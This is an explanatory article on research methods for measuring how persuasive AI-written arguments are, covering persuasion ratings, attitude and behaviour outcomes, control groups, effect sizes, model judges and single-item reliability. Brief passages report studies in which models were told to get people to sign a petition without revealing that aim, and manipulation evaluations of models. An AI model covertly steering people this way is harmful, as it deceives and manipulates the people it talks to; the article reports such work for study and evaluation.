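# Measuring how persuasive AI-written arguments are: ratings, intentions and behaviour

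## What a persuasion experiment measures

An AI persuasion experiment tests whether text from a language model changes what people think, intend or do. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text in reply to what a person types. Researchers usually recruit participants online, have some of them read an argument by the model or chat with the model, and then record their answers or actions. The field is young, but it already spans many topics. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey that covers work from January 2022 onwards and was later extended to October 2025, includes experiments on politics, public health, online shopping, misinformation and charity.

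AI companies and governments run these experiments as well as academics. Companies publish results in model cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods behind the manipulation results in Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with university researchers on two experiments with 14,779 British adults, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In such documents, a figure for how persuasive an AI is can measure any of four different things.

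### Four outcomes

Suppose a woman reads an AI-written argument for eating less meat and rates it 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness. Her opinion doesn't change, because she already thought people should eat less meat. When a researcher asks whether she intends to cut down herself, she gives the same lukewarm answer she would have given the day before. She eats chicken for dinner, as she had planned.

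Her 7 is a *persuasion rating*, a person's own judgement of how persuasive an argument is. The research literature calls this perceived message effectiveness. The other three outcomes measure the reader rather than the argument. *Attitude change* is how much her agreement with or support for something changes, which here is zero. A *behavioural intention* is what she says she will do, or how likely she says she is to do it. A *behavioural outcome* is something she does that the researcher records, such as signing a petition, giving money or choosing a meal. A researcher who asked only for her rating would conclude that the argument was highly persuasive, even though it did not change what she ate.

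An argument can also get a low rating and still change behaviour. Her neighbour might find the same argument preachy and rate it 2, but buy lentils on Saturday because they remembered one figure about bowel cancer. Noels and colleagues class ratings as a proxy because a message can score well without changing the reader's own stance.

People like the woman in the example appear in real data. In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with an AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support a petition, but affected signing mainly among people who already supported it. A robustness check suggested that this difference did not arise because supporters were already too near the top of the attitude scale to move higher. An experimenter who measured only attitudes would have missed most of the effect on supporters.

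A study's label for an outcome is a poor guide to what it measured. *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (Ahnert, Wurth and colleagues, 2025) lists under "behavioral change" a question about how far an argument made the respondent consider changing behaviour. The answer is an opinion about the argument's influence, so it is closer to a persuasion rating than to a measure of what people eat. Reviews can also mix outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled measures ranging from ratings and policy support to intentions and compliance.

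### Random assignment and the control condition

A persuasion rating needs only one person and one argument, but measuring a *persuasive effect* (called "actual message effectiveness" in the literature) requires a comparison. The effect is the difference between what a reader thinks, intends or does after reading the argument and what she would have thought, intended or done without it, and nobody can observe the same person both ways.

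Random assignment gets round this by comparing groups. Software randomly assigns each participant to one *condition*, meaning one version of the treatment. In the *control condition*, people get no persuasive argument, or a text or conversation on something unrelated. Because assignment is random, the groups contain on average the same share of vegetarians, cattle farmers and people in a bad mood. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the treatment is the remaining explanation. The persuasive effect is the average outcome in the treatment group minus the average in the control group.

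Noels and colleagues recount an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues on propaganda. Of the people who read an article written by GPT-3, an early language model, 43.5% agreed with the article's thesis, compared with 24.4% of a control group who read nothing. The article's effect is the difference between the two groups, 19.1 percentage points.

Comparing people with their own earlier answers is weaker than comparing them with a control group. Karakaş and Jaeger, in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, had 101 people talk with ChatGPT-4o about meat, and found them less committed to eating it afterwards. The chatbot may well have caused the change, but people's answers also drift when they meet the same question twice, and ten minutes' thought about meat might shift them with no chatbot present. A control group that talked about houseplants would show how much answers drift without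 a conversation about meat. It would not rule out *demand effects*, where participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer to match, because only the people who discussed meat would have a conversation that hinted at the researcher's aim.

What a persuasion experiment measures depends on what its control group does. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI about neutral subjects such as recycling or artificial sweeteners, so their comparison removes any effect of simply chatting with an AI. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards slanted to one side, so their comparison captures only what a conversation adds to reading one-sided information. The same model could therefore seem much more persuasive when compared with a control group given nothing on the issue than with one that read the cards.

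Some experimenters leave out the control and compare arguments only with each other. This shows which argument is more persuasive (relative persuasiveness) but not whether either one persuades at all (absolute persuasiveness). *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* draws this distinction and warns that the differences between alternative versions of a message are small and highly variable.

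Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if people stay in the study. If an argument for eating less meat annoys meat lovers so much that they quit, the remaining treatment group will favour eating less meat more than the control group does, even if the argument changed no one's mind. Researchers therefore report how many participants left after assignment and whether some conditions lost more than others. In the two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 4.0% and 2.9% of participants left, with no sign that dropout differed between models or persuasion strategies.

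### A written argument or a conversation

In the simpler kind of treatment, participants read a single text that the model wrote in advance. In the other, they have a conversation with the model, which can answer each participant's objections. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed two to ten turns, and the average conversation lasted 4.9 turns and seven minutes. They instructed the models to get the participant to sign a petition without revealing that aim.

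If two hundred people read the same written argument, a researcher can credit the result to that text. If they each chat with a model instead, they read two hundred different texts and share only the model and its instructions, so the result can be credited only to that set-up. In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues crossed five models with three types of conversation, making 15 conditions. A good result for one condition shows that this model persuades with this kind of instruction, but not which sentence persuaded people. A rating after a conversation is also harder to interpret, because the participant may be judging the chatbot's manners or patience as well as its argument.

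### Percentage points and standardised effects

Researchers report effects either in percentage points or as relative changes. A *percentage point* (pp) is a difference of one in a hundred people. The GPT-3 article raised agreement from 24.4% to 43.5%, an increase of 19.1pp. The same change is a 78% increase in relative terms, which sounds much larger.

Researchers also use "percentage point" for one point on a 0–100 scale of support. A five-point increase in petition signing means that five more people in every hundred signed, but a five-point increase in average support could mean that everyone moved by five points or that one person in ten moved by fifty.

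A *standardised effect*, written *d* or *g*, is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average:

$$d = \frac{\text{treatment mean} - \text{control mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose support for a meat-free day in the canteen averages 50 out of 100 in the control group and 55 among people who read an argument for it. Dividing the 5-point difference by a standard deviation of 25 gives a standardised effect of 0.20, and multiplying 0.20 by 25 converts it back to points. If the participants' support had varied less, with a standard deviation of 20, the same 5 points would give an effect of 0.25, so a standardised effect can be larger without anyone being more persuaded.

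The standard deviation of a yes/no outcome is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share who say yes. In the propaganda experiment's control group that share was 24.4%, which gives a standard deviation of 0.43, so the effect of 0.191 is about 0.44 standard deviations. The formula never gives more than 0.5, so dividing an effect by 0.5 gives its minimum size in standard deviations. This helps when a paper reports its outcomes in different units. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found effects of 0.15 standard deviations on support for a petition and 19.7 percentage points on signing it. The effect on signing was therefore at least 0.197 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.39 standard deviations, which is well over twice the effect on support.

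Papers differ in which standard deviation they divide by. In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) use the control group's standard deviation before treatment where they can. Hölbling and colleagues use Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples. With 200 people per group, the correction is about 0.2 per cent, which is small enough to ignore.

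Green and colleagues pooled 112 attempts to get people to eat less meat and other animal products, covering about 87,000 people. They counted only what participants ate, often by their own report, at least a day after the attempt began. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. If the number of meat meals people eat in a week had a standard deviation of four, that would be about one fewer meat meal every three or four weeks.

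### Why intentions stand in for actions

People eat over weeks, mostly in kitchens where no researcher is present, so many experimenters ask what people intend to do. They usually justify this with the theory of planned behaviour. Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, describes an intention as a sign of how hard someone is willing to try. It depends on the person's attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they perceive (the "subjective norm"), and how easy or difficult they expect the behaviour to be ("perceived behavioural control"). The woman with the chicken has a favourable attitude, but her family may expect a roast on Sundays, and she may not know how to cook chickpeas.

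Under the theory, an intention leads to action only as far as the person can decide freely. A worker whose canteen serves one main course may intend to eat less meat and still eat the meat stew. *Theory of Planned Behaviour*, a review on Newcastle University's site, notes that later versions account for this by letting perceived control strengthen or weaken the link from intention to action. Ajzen also requires the question to match the behaviour, so a study predicting gifts to the Red Cross should ask about giving money to the Red Cross rather than giving in general. By that standard, "I intend to eat less meat" is a loose match for an outcome such as what someone eats for lunch on Thursday.

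Intention is an imperfect stand-in for behaviour. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, combined 185 studies and found that the theory accounted for 39% of the differences between people in intention and 27% in behaviour. It accounted for 31% when people reported their own behaviour, but 21% when the behaviour was observed or measured objectively. Some of the apparent link between intention and self-reported behaviour is probably due to people keeping their answers consistent. These figures also compare people who already differ in what they intend, so they don't show whether an argument that raises intentions also changes behaviour. Green and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does. Of the ten largest effects in an earlier meta-analysis of meat reduction, nine were on attitudes or intentions, and the tenth came from a study without random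 assignment.

### An invented study

From here on, the worked examples use numbers from a made-up experiment. A language model writes three arguments for eating less meat, one about health, one about the environment and one about animal welfare. Software randomly assigns 800 meat-eating adults to four groups of 200. Three groups read one argument each, and the control group reads a text of similar length about mustard.

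This design has a precedent in *Lowering Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption* (Dijkstra and Rotelli, 2022), which randomised 139 Italians to texts on the same three themes or to the control text about mustard, and asked them two weeks later what they had eaten. Among people who ate a lot of meat at the start, those who read the health text reported eating less red meat than those who read the control or environmental text.

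The invented study has only two questions, both on a 1–7 scale. Participants who read an argument rate how persuasive they found it, and all participants rate how much they agree that they intend to eat less meat. The respondents are people, but the wording follows Ahnert and colleagues, whose respondents were language models playing an easy and a hard-to-persuade person. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes an automated test that adapts their set-up and also uses a simulated listener.

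| Text | Mean persuasion rating | Mean intention | Effect on intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 4.8 | 3.9 | +0.4 |
| Environment | 5.1 | 3.7 | +0.2 |
| Animal welfare | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.3 |
| Mustard (control) | none | 3.5 | – |

The control group read no argument about meat, so it has no persuasion rating. A rating of 5.1 therefore has no baseline for comparison, and the persuasive effect can be calculated only from the intention column. The health argument's effect is 0.4 points, or 0.27 standard deviations (0.4 ÷ 1.5). The scale runs from 1 to 7, a range of six points, so the same effect is 6.7 points on a 0–100 scale (0.4 ÷ 6 × 100).

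The environmental argument has the best rating and the smallest effect on intention, but two hundred people per group are too few to show that ratings are misleading. The difference between any two group means has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way (1.96 × 1.5 × √(2/200)). The health argument's effect of 0.4 is larger than that margin, but its lead of 0.2 over the environmental argument is smaller, so the order of the three arguments on intention could easily be due to chance.

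## Asking people how persuasive an argument is

The persuasion ratings in the invented study come from one question with seven possible answers, so they are about the easiest measure to collect in persuasion research. Thomas, Masthoff and Oren (2019), in *Can I Influence You?*, explain why researchers often settle for ratings. Recording what people eat, for example, requires food diaries, which are tedious and often unreliable, and outside events such as the weather can change how people behave. Withholding a useful message from a control group can also be unethical. A researcher with fifty candidate arguments can have people rate all of them in an afternoon, then test only the highest-rated few in a more demanding experiment.

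Questions about persuasiveness vary a great deal. Thomas and colleagues collected 60 rating items from 15 papers. The items covered, for example, whether a message was logical, whether it was polite, and whether it would make the reader reconsider their behaviour. Most of the papers did not report how the researchers had built or checked their questions.

### One question or several

The simplest format is a single question such as "How persuasive was this argument?", answered from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). This is a *Likert item*, a question with a short row of ordered options. It takes a few seconds to answer and researchers don't have to explain it, so it suits studies in which people rate many arguments. But readers interpret "persuasive" differently. Two readers might both give an argument for eating less meat a 6, one because it is well written and the other because it made her consider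 eating less meat. A single answer also contains a fair amount of random error.

A multi-item scale averages the answers to several related questions, so the score doesn't depend on a single word. In *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions*, Baig, Noar and colleagues (2020) had smokers rate health messages from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on six statements, including "This message is powerful", "This message is informative" and "This message is convincing". With separate items, a researcher can also see when a message frightened people without telling them anything new.

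Researchers usually check such a scale with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the rest. The six smoking items had an alpha of 0.94. A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure persuasiveness, since six near-synonyms for "well written" would also be consistent. Length is another drawback. Rating five arguments on nine questions each takes 45 answers, and by the fourth argument some participants will be giving the same answer to every question.

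### Choosing and ranking

Participants can also read two arguments and choose between them, instead of rating one. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, showed people a short text next to a language model's rewrite of it. Raters picked the text with more persuasive language and said whether it had marginally, moderately or heavily more. They could not choose a tie, and "marginally" meant "If I have to choose, I would lean toward the selected one". Gullison and Fu (2025), in *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, asked a similar question about pairs of vaccination messages.

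Asking people to choose the more persuasive of two arguments avoids differences in how they use a rating scale. Someone who gives every argument a 6 and someone who gives every argument a 3 may still prefer the same one, and a forced choice shows this. But the result is only relative, because people have to pick one argument even if both are bad.

Pauli and colleagues converted each answer to a score from −3 to 3 and averaged three raters per pair. An average near zero can mean that the raters see little difference, or that some see a large difference but disagree about its direction. Scores of 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33, and so do scores of 3, 1 and −3. Anyone using such averages should report the spread as well.

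Across 2,697 pairs, the raters' agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is good for a subjective judgement, but the researchers had 15.9% of the annotations redone, some because raters failed attention checks and some because raters agreed too little with each other. Redoing the second group will have raised the figure. The researchers asked raters about persuasive language, and they state that they did not measure whether a text persuades.

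The number of possible pairs grows quickly. Three arguments make three pairs, but fifty make 1,225 (50 × 49 ÷ 2). Researchers therefore collect some of the pairs and estimate the rest, often with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each argument a strength and assumes that the odds of one argument beating another equal the ratio of their strengths:

$$\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \frac{\text{strength of } A}{\text{strength of } B}$$

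Suppose 60% of readers prefer the environmental argument to the health argument (odds of 1.5), and 70% prefer it to the animal welfare argument (odds of 2.33). The model then predicts that 61% of readers will prefer the health argument to the animal welfare argument (odds of 2.33 ÷ 1.5, or 1.56). If only 40% do, a single scale from weak to strong does not describe these arguments well.

Noels and colleagues list several early AI studies that asked people to choose between two texts. In one of them, AutoPersuade (2024), Saenger and colleagues had crowd workers pick the more persuasive of two arguments for veganism. Such choices show which argument readers prefer, but not how much it persuades them.

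Ranking extends the choice to three or more arguments. A ranking of three arguments contains three paired choices, so each participant provides more information. Ranking also takes more effort, and the middle of a ranking of ten essays is likely to be guesswork. Ranks also don't show how far apart the arguments are, since first and second place may be almost tied. In a simpler version, people pick only their favourite. In a marketing study that Noels and colleagues describe, participants saw four advertisements and the researchers recorded which one each person clicked.

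Both formats require people to read several arguments, so the researcher can't tell which one changed a participant's mind. In the invented study, where each person reads one text, the researcher would need a separate group to choose between the texts or rank them.

### Judging the message or its effect

Baig and colleagues compared what researchers call *message perceptions* and *effects perceptions* in a trial with 703 adult smokers in California. A message perception is a judgement about the text, such as "This is convincing", while an effects perception is a judgement about what the text did to the reader, such as "This makes me want to quit".

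For three weeks, researchers put messages on the smokers' cigarette packs. Some smokers got facts about chemicals in smoke, for example that formaldehyde causes throat cancer, while the control group got requests not to litter. At the last visit, everyone rated their messages on the six message items and three effects items, such as "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke". They also reported whether they had tried to quit in the past week.

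The two kinds of rating had a correlation of 0.82, so they shared about two-thirds of their variation (0.82² = 0.67). An earlier study by Dillard and Ye had found them so closely related that it treated them as interchangeable. Baig and colleagues entered both into the same statistical model to see what each added after accounting for the other. Message perceptions were associated with how much attention smokers paid to the labels (a coefficient of 0.82). Effects perceptions were associated with quit attempts (0.66), forgoing a cigarette (0.53) and stubbing one out early (0.36).

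Message perceptions had a negative coefficient for quit attempts (−0.35), but this does not show that convincing messages put people off quitting. If the coefficients are standardised in the usual way, the simple correlation with quit attempts is −0.35 + 0.82 × 0.66, or about 0.19, for message perceptions and 0.66 − 0.82 × 0.35, or about 0.37, for effects perceptions. Both are positive, and the link is stronger for effects perceptions. When two measures overlap this much, a model that holds one constant can easily give the other a misleading sign, and Baig and colleagues warn that the negative result may be a statistical anomaly.

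One weakness of the trial is that smokers gave their ratings and reported their behaviour at the same visit, so a man who had just tried to quit might have credited the label on his pack. Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale*, collected ratings and behaviour reports three weeks apart. They showed 3,001 Australian drinkers a message such as "Keep count of your drinks", and 1,749 of them later reported how often they had followed the advice. After adjusting for earlier habits, items about the message's effect on the drinker, such as "motivates me to reduce the amount of alcohol I drink", predicted later behaviour better (a coefficient of 0.17) than items on whether the message was believable and easy to understand (0.07). When both sets were in the model, the second set no longer added anything detectable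 to the prediction.

These are modest person-level correlations, meaning that people who gave higher ratings also did more of what the message recommended. They don't establish that the highest-rated message would change behaviour the most. Baig and colleagues also suggest that a message with poor effects ratings can be ruled out, because good ratings are necessary, though not sufficient, for a message to work. But their data are compatible with cases like the neighbour who rated an argument 2 and still bought lentils.

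Effects items require readers to know what caused their feelings. A smoker who has wanted to quit for years may agree that a label "makes me" want to, even if the label changed nothing. The items are also similar to questions about intentions, which probably explains part of their strong link with intentions in the smoking trial.

The choice of items also changes the score. The Australian drinkers rated the same messages an average of 4.1 out of 5 on the two message items and 3.1 on the four effects items. A model whose arguments average 4.1 in one study may therefore be no more persuasive than one whose arguments average 3.1 in another.

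### Oneself or other people

Questions about an argument's effects are usually about the reader, but they can also be about people in general or a particular stranger. Thomas and colleagues found that this difference matters when they built a nine-item scale from 249 ratings of healthy-eating messages. Answers to "This message causes a change in my behavior" fell into a different group from answers to "This message has the potential to influence user behavior". The second item also uses the softer phrase "has the potential to", so the change of person may not fully explain the result.

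People tend to expect a persuasive message to move others more than themselves, a pattern that W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. A keen meat-eater might therefore rate the animal welfare argument 2 for its effect on him and 6 for its effect on "most people". The 6 is his prediction about people he has never met, whom he imagines to be softer-hearted. The gap can shrink or reverse for messages that people are proud to be moved by, such as appeals to give blood.

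Sometimes researchers can only get a forecast of whether a message would persuade its target. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, tested AI-written replies to abusive comments on Reddit, a discussion site. People who post abusive comments are unlikely to fill in a survey about the reply, so paid online workers judged the replies instead. One item was "The response would persuade the author of the toxic post to re-engage" in a civil way, and another was about steering the whole conversation back to civility.

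The raters hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.002 for the first item and 0.003 for the second, partly because most answers sat in a narrow band just above the middle of the scale. Still, among 2,444 people who saw only the comment and the reply, the same model's replies scored higher on average on the first item when it had also read the preceding conversation and the user's past comments. Averaging this many answers makes it possible to detect small differences. If individual answers have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 2,444 answers has a standard error of only 0.02 (1 ÷ √2,444).

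Even when an average of persuasiveness ratings is precise, the ratings are still guesses about what will persuade people. Cima and colleagues describe their result as perceived potential rather than actual persuasion, and cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which tailored replies could make abuse worse, while generic warnings reduced it.

The table gives wordings for each kind of judgement, with versions for the meat study.

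| What the rater judges | Published wording | Source | Version for the meat study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message | "This message is convincing" | Baig and colleagues | This argument is convincing |
| Its effect on oneself | "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke" | Baig and colleagues | This argument makes me want to eat less meat |
| Its effect on people in general | "This message has the potential to influence user behavior" | Thomas and colleagues | This argument could get people to eat less meat |
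| Its effect on a particular person | "The response would persuade the author of the toxic post to re-engage" civilly | Cima and colleagues | This argument would persuade a keen meat-eater to eat less meat |

For an experiment on the readers' own diets, the second row is the natural choice.

### Who rates, and which arguments

Ratings depend heavily on who gives them. Karinshak et al., in *Working with AI to Persuade* (2023), compared Covid vaccination messages by GPT-3 with messages by the CDC, the US public health agency. Each of 852 people read one message without learning who wrote it, and rated it on a four-item scale of effectiveness (one item was "This message made me stop and think") and a nine-item scale of argument strength. GPT-3's messages scored higher on both. The effectiveness ratings, out of 5, look like this when split by whether the rater was vaccinated:

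| Author | Vaccinated raters | Unvaccinated raters |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | 3.73 | 2.73 |
| GPT-3 | 3.77 | 2.98 |

Ratings differ by 0.04 or 0.25 points between authors, but by 0.79 or 1.00 between vaccinated and unvaccinated readers. The same CDC messages would average 3.53 in a sample that was 80% vaccinated and 3.23 in one that was half vaccinated. Vaccinated people like messages that support the choice they have already made. For a campaign aimed at unvaccinated people, the relevant ratings are in the right-hand column, which covers less than a third of the sample.

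Experts are useful raters for some purposes, such as spotting false claims that ordinary readers would find convincing. Pauli and colleagues recruited arts and humanities graduates because they expected them to be good at recognising persuasive language. But an expert who rates a vaccination message is predicting how people unlike her will react, so her rating has the same weakness as any other judgement about strangers.

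Karinshak et al. used their own judgement to pick which GPT-3 messages to test. In the most successful of their early trials, they judged only 16 of 52 messages accurate, relevant and persuasive enough in intent to use unedited. They then chose ten messages to represent GPT-3's best output and compared them with ten CDC messages, which they assumed to be of professional quality and did not filter in the same way. The result therefore applies to GPT-3 messages selected by people, not to its typical output. In a second experiment with 1,496 people, the unlabelled GPT-3 messages again scored higher on effectiveness, 3.61 to 3.42. This makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance in the choice of raters, but the second experiment used the same twenty messages with slight edits, so chance in the choice of messages could still be the explanation.

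*ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?* (Beckmann, Link and Bachl, 2025) found the opposite. In the study, 294 people in Germany rated eight arguments for flu vaccination, four by ChatGPT and four by German health institutions, again without being told who wrote them. The institutions' arguments averaged 3.59 out of 5 for strength and ChatGPT's averaged 3.35. The researchers here drew one argument per topic at random from each source, without first filtering out ChatGPT's weaker arguments. A follow-up with 1,029 people tested the effect of author labels.

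Beckmann and colleagues suggest that their result differs because Karinshak et al. had shown GPT-3 examples of official messages. The hand-picking seems at least as likely a cause, and the studies also differed in country, disease and language. Four arguments per source is also very few. The two sources scored within 0.01 of each other on protection against serious illness and on protecting the healthcare system. Most of the gap came from one topic, reducing one's own risk, where the experts scored 3.70 and ChatGPT 3.11. Without that topic, the gap falls from 0.24 to about 0.10. A different random draw might have removed the gap.

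Both studies used GPT-3, so neither shows how well current models write. Researchers also no longer use ratings as the main outcome. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people's political attitudes changed in three experiments with 4,829 participants. The British petition experiments of 2026 recorded signatures as well as attitudes. Ratings are still useful for choosing which arguments to test for effects on attitudes and behaviour, if researchers report how many arguments the model wrote and how the selection was made.

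### Language models as judges

A language model can also rate arguments, and it can score thousands overnight. The simplest method is to give the model the argument and the same question a person would get. Pauli and colleagues instead trained a small model on the human choices they had collected, to predict which of two texts people would find more persuasive and by how much. They report that it works well across different kinds of text.

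A judge that compares two texts may favour whichever comes first. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* adapted nine published automated tests to a common set-up and used this remedy for the two that compared texts in pairs.

Some researchers have a model play the reader instead. In an early example, *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023) had one model write arguments about climate change for another model playing a sceptic, which then reported whether it had changed its view. Human judges also evaluated how persuasive the arguments were. According to the summary in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), the simulated sceptics responded to appeals based on trust and support much as people did, but people gave more weight to factual knowledge. Someone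 using the simulated sceptics to choose climate arguments would therefore have chosen too few that contained facts.

The later paper *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* reports that, where researchers have checked automated methods against people, agreement is strong for methods that score arguments and mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour. This suggests that a model judge is a better substitute for human ratings of persuasiveness than for measurements of persuasive effect. Even as raters, model judges can be misled. Noels and colleagues cite a study in which model judges chose a known falsehood over the truth when the false side argued with confidence.

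Automated tests also disagree with each other. When the nine tests ranked the same fifteen models, seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Excluding one test with unreliable scores, the average rank correlation between tests was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A model that declined to manipulate someone scored zero, the same as one that tried and failed, which lowered agreement between tests by about a quarter. The kind of task seemed to affect agreement more than the scoring method did, although eight tests are too few to be sure.

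Simpler automatic measures can do worse still. Cima and colleagues scored their model's replies to abusive comments with formulas for word overlap, readability and similar features, then compared the resulting ranking of model versions with the human ranking. The rank correlation was −0.05 with raters who saw only the comment and reply, and −0.43 with raters who also saw the context. These figures are rough because only seven versions were ranked. One version that the formulas placed among the best mostly failed to address the abuse, and one of its replies was "I think you're confusing 'BS' with 'BS'."

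Researchers who want to use a model judge should therefore have people rate some of the same arguments and report the *argument-level correlation*, which shows whether arguments that score higher with people also score higher with the model. Having many people rate each argument does not make up for having few arguments. If there is no real relationship, the correlation has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of arguments. With 15 arguments the standard error is 0.27, so a correlation of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. With 100 arguments it is 0.10, and a correlation of 0.4 is unlikely to be due to chance.

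## What a single Likert item can and cannot tell

The invented meat study has one question for each outcome, so its rating and intention are both *single-item measures*. Psychologists have long distrusted these. Allen, Iliescu and Greiff (2022), in *Single Item Measures in Psychological Science*, recall that many researchers saw using one as among the surest ways to get a paper rejected. The distrust is partly deserved, but some of their faults matter much less in an experiment than in a clinical test of one patient.

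### Random error

A woman who rates the health argument 5 might have given it a 4 if she had been hungrier or had read it more slowly. Accidents like these add *random error* to her answer. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than random error:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of observed scores}}$$

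If the ratings in the meat study have a standard deviation of 1.5 (a variance of 2.25) and a reliability of 0.60, then 40% of the variance, or 0.9, is random error. A typical answer would then be about one point away from the person's true opinion (√0.9 ≈ 0.95), which is a lot on a seven-point scale.

Random error makes two measures look less closely related than they are. The *attenuation formula* shows by how much:

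$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Suppose the correlation between people's ratings and their intentions is 0.35, and the two questions have reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.65. Dividing 0.35 by √(0.60 × 0.65) gives a correlation of about 0.56 without random error. Ratings would then share 31% of their variation with intentions, rather than the 12% implied by the raw correlation. The corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliabilities, which are often guesses. With reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.80, it would be only 0.45, so researchers should report the uncorrected figure alongside it.

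In a comparison between groups, random error doesn't push the difference up or down on average. If the health argument raises intentions by 0.4 points, a noisy question will still show 0.4 points in the long run. But the noise increases the standard deviation, which makes the standardised effect smaller and the experiment less likely to detect it. The number of people per group that an experiment needs for 80% power (a four in five chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level) is roughly:

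$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2 \times \text{reliability}}$$

If a perfect measure would show a standardised effect (*d*) of 0.20, a study needs about 392 people per group with that measure and about 653 with a question that has a reliability of 0.60.

One remedy is a multi-item scale, in which some of the errors cancel out. The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts the reliability of *k* equally good items from the reliability of one, written ρ:

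$$\text{reliability of } k \text{ items} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

| Measure | Reliability | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect measure | 1.00 | 392 |
| One item | 0.60 | 653 |
| Two items | 0.75 | 523 |
| Four items | 0.86 | 457 |

In a study with four groups, going from one item to four saves nearly 800 participants, at the price of three more questions each.

Extra questions help less if they are near-copies. Spearman–Brown assumes that the errors in different items are unrelated, but a reader's bad mood can lower their ratings of both "This argument is convincing" and "This argument is compelling". Bergkvist and Rossiter (2007), in *The predictive validity of multiple-item versus single-item measures of the same constructs*, cite a calculation by Drolet and Morrison for errors that correlate at 0.60. Two such items contain as much information as 1.25 items with unrelated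 errors, and even an infinite number contain only as much as 1.67.

With errors like that, four items would have a reliability of 0.68 and the study would need about 575 people per group. Cronbach's alpha would overstate the reliability, at about 0.95, because it counts shared error as agreement between the items. Researchers who add items should therefore vary the content of the items and put other questions between them, rather than reword the same question.

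These figures measure how well a question distinguishes between people. Persuasion researchers often want to distinguish between arguments instead, and for that they can average over many raters. Suppose the true average ratings of a set of arguments have a standard deviation of 0.3, and each person rates one argument. With 20 raters per argument, the reliability of the averages is 0.3² / (0.3² + 2.25/20) = 0.44. With 200 raters, it is 0.89. A mediocre question that ranks arguments badly in a small study can therefore rank them well in a large one.

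### Estimating the reliability of one question

Researchers cannot calculate the reliability of a single question from one sitting. Cronbach's alpha, for example, requires at least two items. If 200 people give answers ranging from 2 to 7, they could have settled opinions or be answering almost at random, and the spread would look the same in both cases.

One way to estimate a single item's reliability is a retest, in which the same people answer the same question again later. If their opinions have not changed and they have forgotten their first answer, the correlation between the two answers is the reliability. The estimate is too low if people have changed their minds and too high if they remember their first answer. In *Comparison of different reliability estimation methods for single-item assessment*, Zhang and Colvin (2024) consider retests unsuitable for transient states, and they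 count attitudes among these.

Retests are also harder to interpret in experiments, because the treatment is supposed to change the answers. *More than a free snack*, a study of staff in children's healthcare, omitted a retest because a low correlation between the two sets of answers could have come from either unreliable questions or the programme under study. In the meat study, the researcher could retest the people who read about mustard, since no argument has changed their answers.

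Retest correlations vary widely even between questions in the same format. Matthews, Pineault and Hong (2022), in *Normalizing the Use of Single-Item Measures*, wrote single questions for 91 concepts from research on work and retested them after a day, two weeks and a month. The item "I felt emotionally attached to my organization" had retest correlations of 0.73, 0.78 and 0.69. A question about whether a supervisor was openly hostile or insulting had correlations of 0.47, 0.59 and 0.54.

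A faster method is to repeat the question a few items later in the same questionnaire, before opinions have had time to change. *Reliability for single item measures*, a methods guide, calculates the error variance as half the average squared difference between the two answers. If the average squared difference is 1.8, the error variance is 0.9. That is 40% of a total variance of 2.25, so the reliability is 0.60. Many people will remember their first answer and repeat it, so this method probably overestimates the reliability.

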